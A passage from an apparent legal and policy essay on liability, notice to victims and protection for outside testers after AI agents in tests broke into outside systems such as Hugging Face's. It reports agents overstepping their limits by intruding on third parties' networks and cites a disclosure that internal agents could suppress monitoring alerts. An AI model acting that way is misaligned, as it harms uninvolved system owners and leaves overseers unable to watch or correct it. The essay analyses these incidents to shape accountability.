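In 1932, Hand dealt with a defence similar to OpenAI's. Two tugs had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but he held that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. The decision doesn't bind a California court, and what other developers do is still evidence of what is reasonable. But if every major lab has the same problem, it may only mean that they have all been careless.

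Computer-crime law fits these cases less well. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) requires intent, and Mondaq points out that no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. The law firm Mishcon de Reya identifies a possible gap in Britain's 1990 equivalent, because it is unclear when negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause cyber harm should be an offence. It may therefore be hard to prosecute conduct that would clearly be a crime if a person had done it.

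### Telling the people affected

A lawsuit helps only people who know what happened to them. According to Mondaq, Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before anyone knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Platkin LLP's complaint collects reports of later cases involving outsiders, including a university library, an Australian government health database and the Philadelphia police. Few libraries could work out on their own that an intrusion was part of an experiment.

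The people affected would not reliably find out under the laws described so far. Incident reports under the EU Code and SB 53 go to government offices. Ordinary data-breach laws require the organisation that holds the data to warn the people concerned, so the duty falls on the victim of the break-in and not on the company whose model broke in. For example, after agents accessed five customer datasets at Hugging Face, the platform was left to deal with its customers.

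A testing programme has to create this duty itself, in its rules of engagement and contracts. The first notice should go out within a day, even if it is incomplete. Anthropic took three days to contact the organisations in its July incidents. The notice should give the times, the addresses the traffic came from, the accounts and credentials the model used, and anything the model copied, changed or deleted. A named engineer should be available to answer questions, and the developer should keep the logs until the owner no longer needs them. Company lawyers will often want to hold the notice until they have checked every sentence, so it is best to agree on the wording before any test begins.

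If the model got in through an unknown flaw in someone's software, the developer also owes the maker of that software coordinated disclosure. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that a malicious actor is exploiting a flaw in them. The maker can't give that warning until somebody tells it about the flaw. It is unclear whether an AI agent in a test counts as a malicious actor, but the tester would do better to report the flaw either way.

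### Protecting outside testers

Outsiders find many flaws by testing AI systems without an invitation. They may break the developer's terms of use simply by trying to get a forbidden answer. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, by Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, describes a March 2024 call by 23 AI experts for legal and technical protection for people who test AI systems in good faith. The legal protection was a promise not to sue, and the technical protection was a promise not to suspend the tester's account. Most testers have more reason to fear suspension, because it ends their research at once.

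Several developers' terms at that time protected people who reported ordinary security flaws but not those who studied how a model behaved. Companies also offered some researchers special access, but selected those researchers themselves. Since 2022, the US Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and because it concerns security flaws, it may not protect someone who tests whether a chatbot encourages self-harm.

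The EU Code is a considerable improvement. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their released models for research on systemic risk, and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing or for publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse private data or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. By comparison, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish an account of its gpt-oss review.

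The promise covers only evaluators to whom the company has given access, and a student who finds a flaw on an ordinary account is not clearly one of them. A company also cannot forgive an attack on somebody else's systems, such as those of the retailer's courier. The retailer could publish its own short policy, listing the systems outsiders may test, promising not to sue or ban anyone who follows the policy, and giving an address for reports.

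### Does liability make testing safer?

One argument for liability is that a developer gets the results of a dangerous test, while the owner of a stray server bears part of the risk and has no chance to bargain over it. Having to pay for the damage gives the developer a reason to check the network first. General laws also apply to harms that nobody predicted. Bonta could bring his case even though SB 53 didn't cover the incident, and his investigation produced a figure three times as large as the one OpenAI had published.

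But Bonta's complaint also shows developers' lawyers how disclosure can hurt their clients. The Associated Press reports that he relies on OpenAI's October disclosure that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and on research it published a month later about the difficulty of supervising more capable models. He says OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, and it knew this partly from testing them. Other companies may respond by running fewer tests, describing them more vaguely, or having lawyers direct every investigation in the hope of keeping the findings confidential.

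The fear that the largest developers will test less seems exaggerated, because Article 55 requires them to test, and a company that avoided finding out about a risk may still be liable in negligence for what it should have known. The fear that companies will report less is more serious. California's rules of evidence prevent anyone from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, but they don't give the same clear protection to a frank report on why the repairs were necessary.

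Other industries have found ways to encourage people to disclose mistakes. American pilots can send NASA a confidential account of a mistake, and if they do so within ten days, the aviation regulator will usually waive the penalty for an unintentional violation. The scheme doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and an airline still has to compensate injured passengers. After the University of Michigan's hospitals began to admit medical errors and offer compensation early, new claims against them fell by about a third. This was a before-and-after comparison in one hospital system, so something else may have caused part of the fall, but it is still evidence against the assumption that admitting errors always leads to more lawsuits.

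AI regulators could use the same division. A developer that promptly reported a near miss in a test would face no penalty for what the report revealed, while a developer that hid one would face a larger penalty. Developers would have to compensate outsiders for actual damage, even if they had not been careless. This strict liability would remove one reason to avoid keeping records, because evidence of carelessness in the logs would no longer affect who pays. It would also make tests more expensive, so some developers would run fewer of them on the open internet. That is probably good if they move those tests to sealed networks.

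A duty to pay compensation gives a company too little financial reason to prevent harm it could never pay for. Platkin LLP's complaint cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A regulator therefore needs the power to examine the arrangements for the most dangerous tests before testing starts. For smaller harms, such as damage to a dentist's booking system, it would be enough to require the developer to pay and to report the damage within a day.
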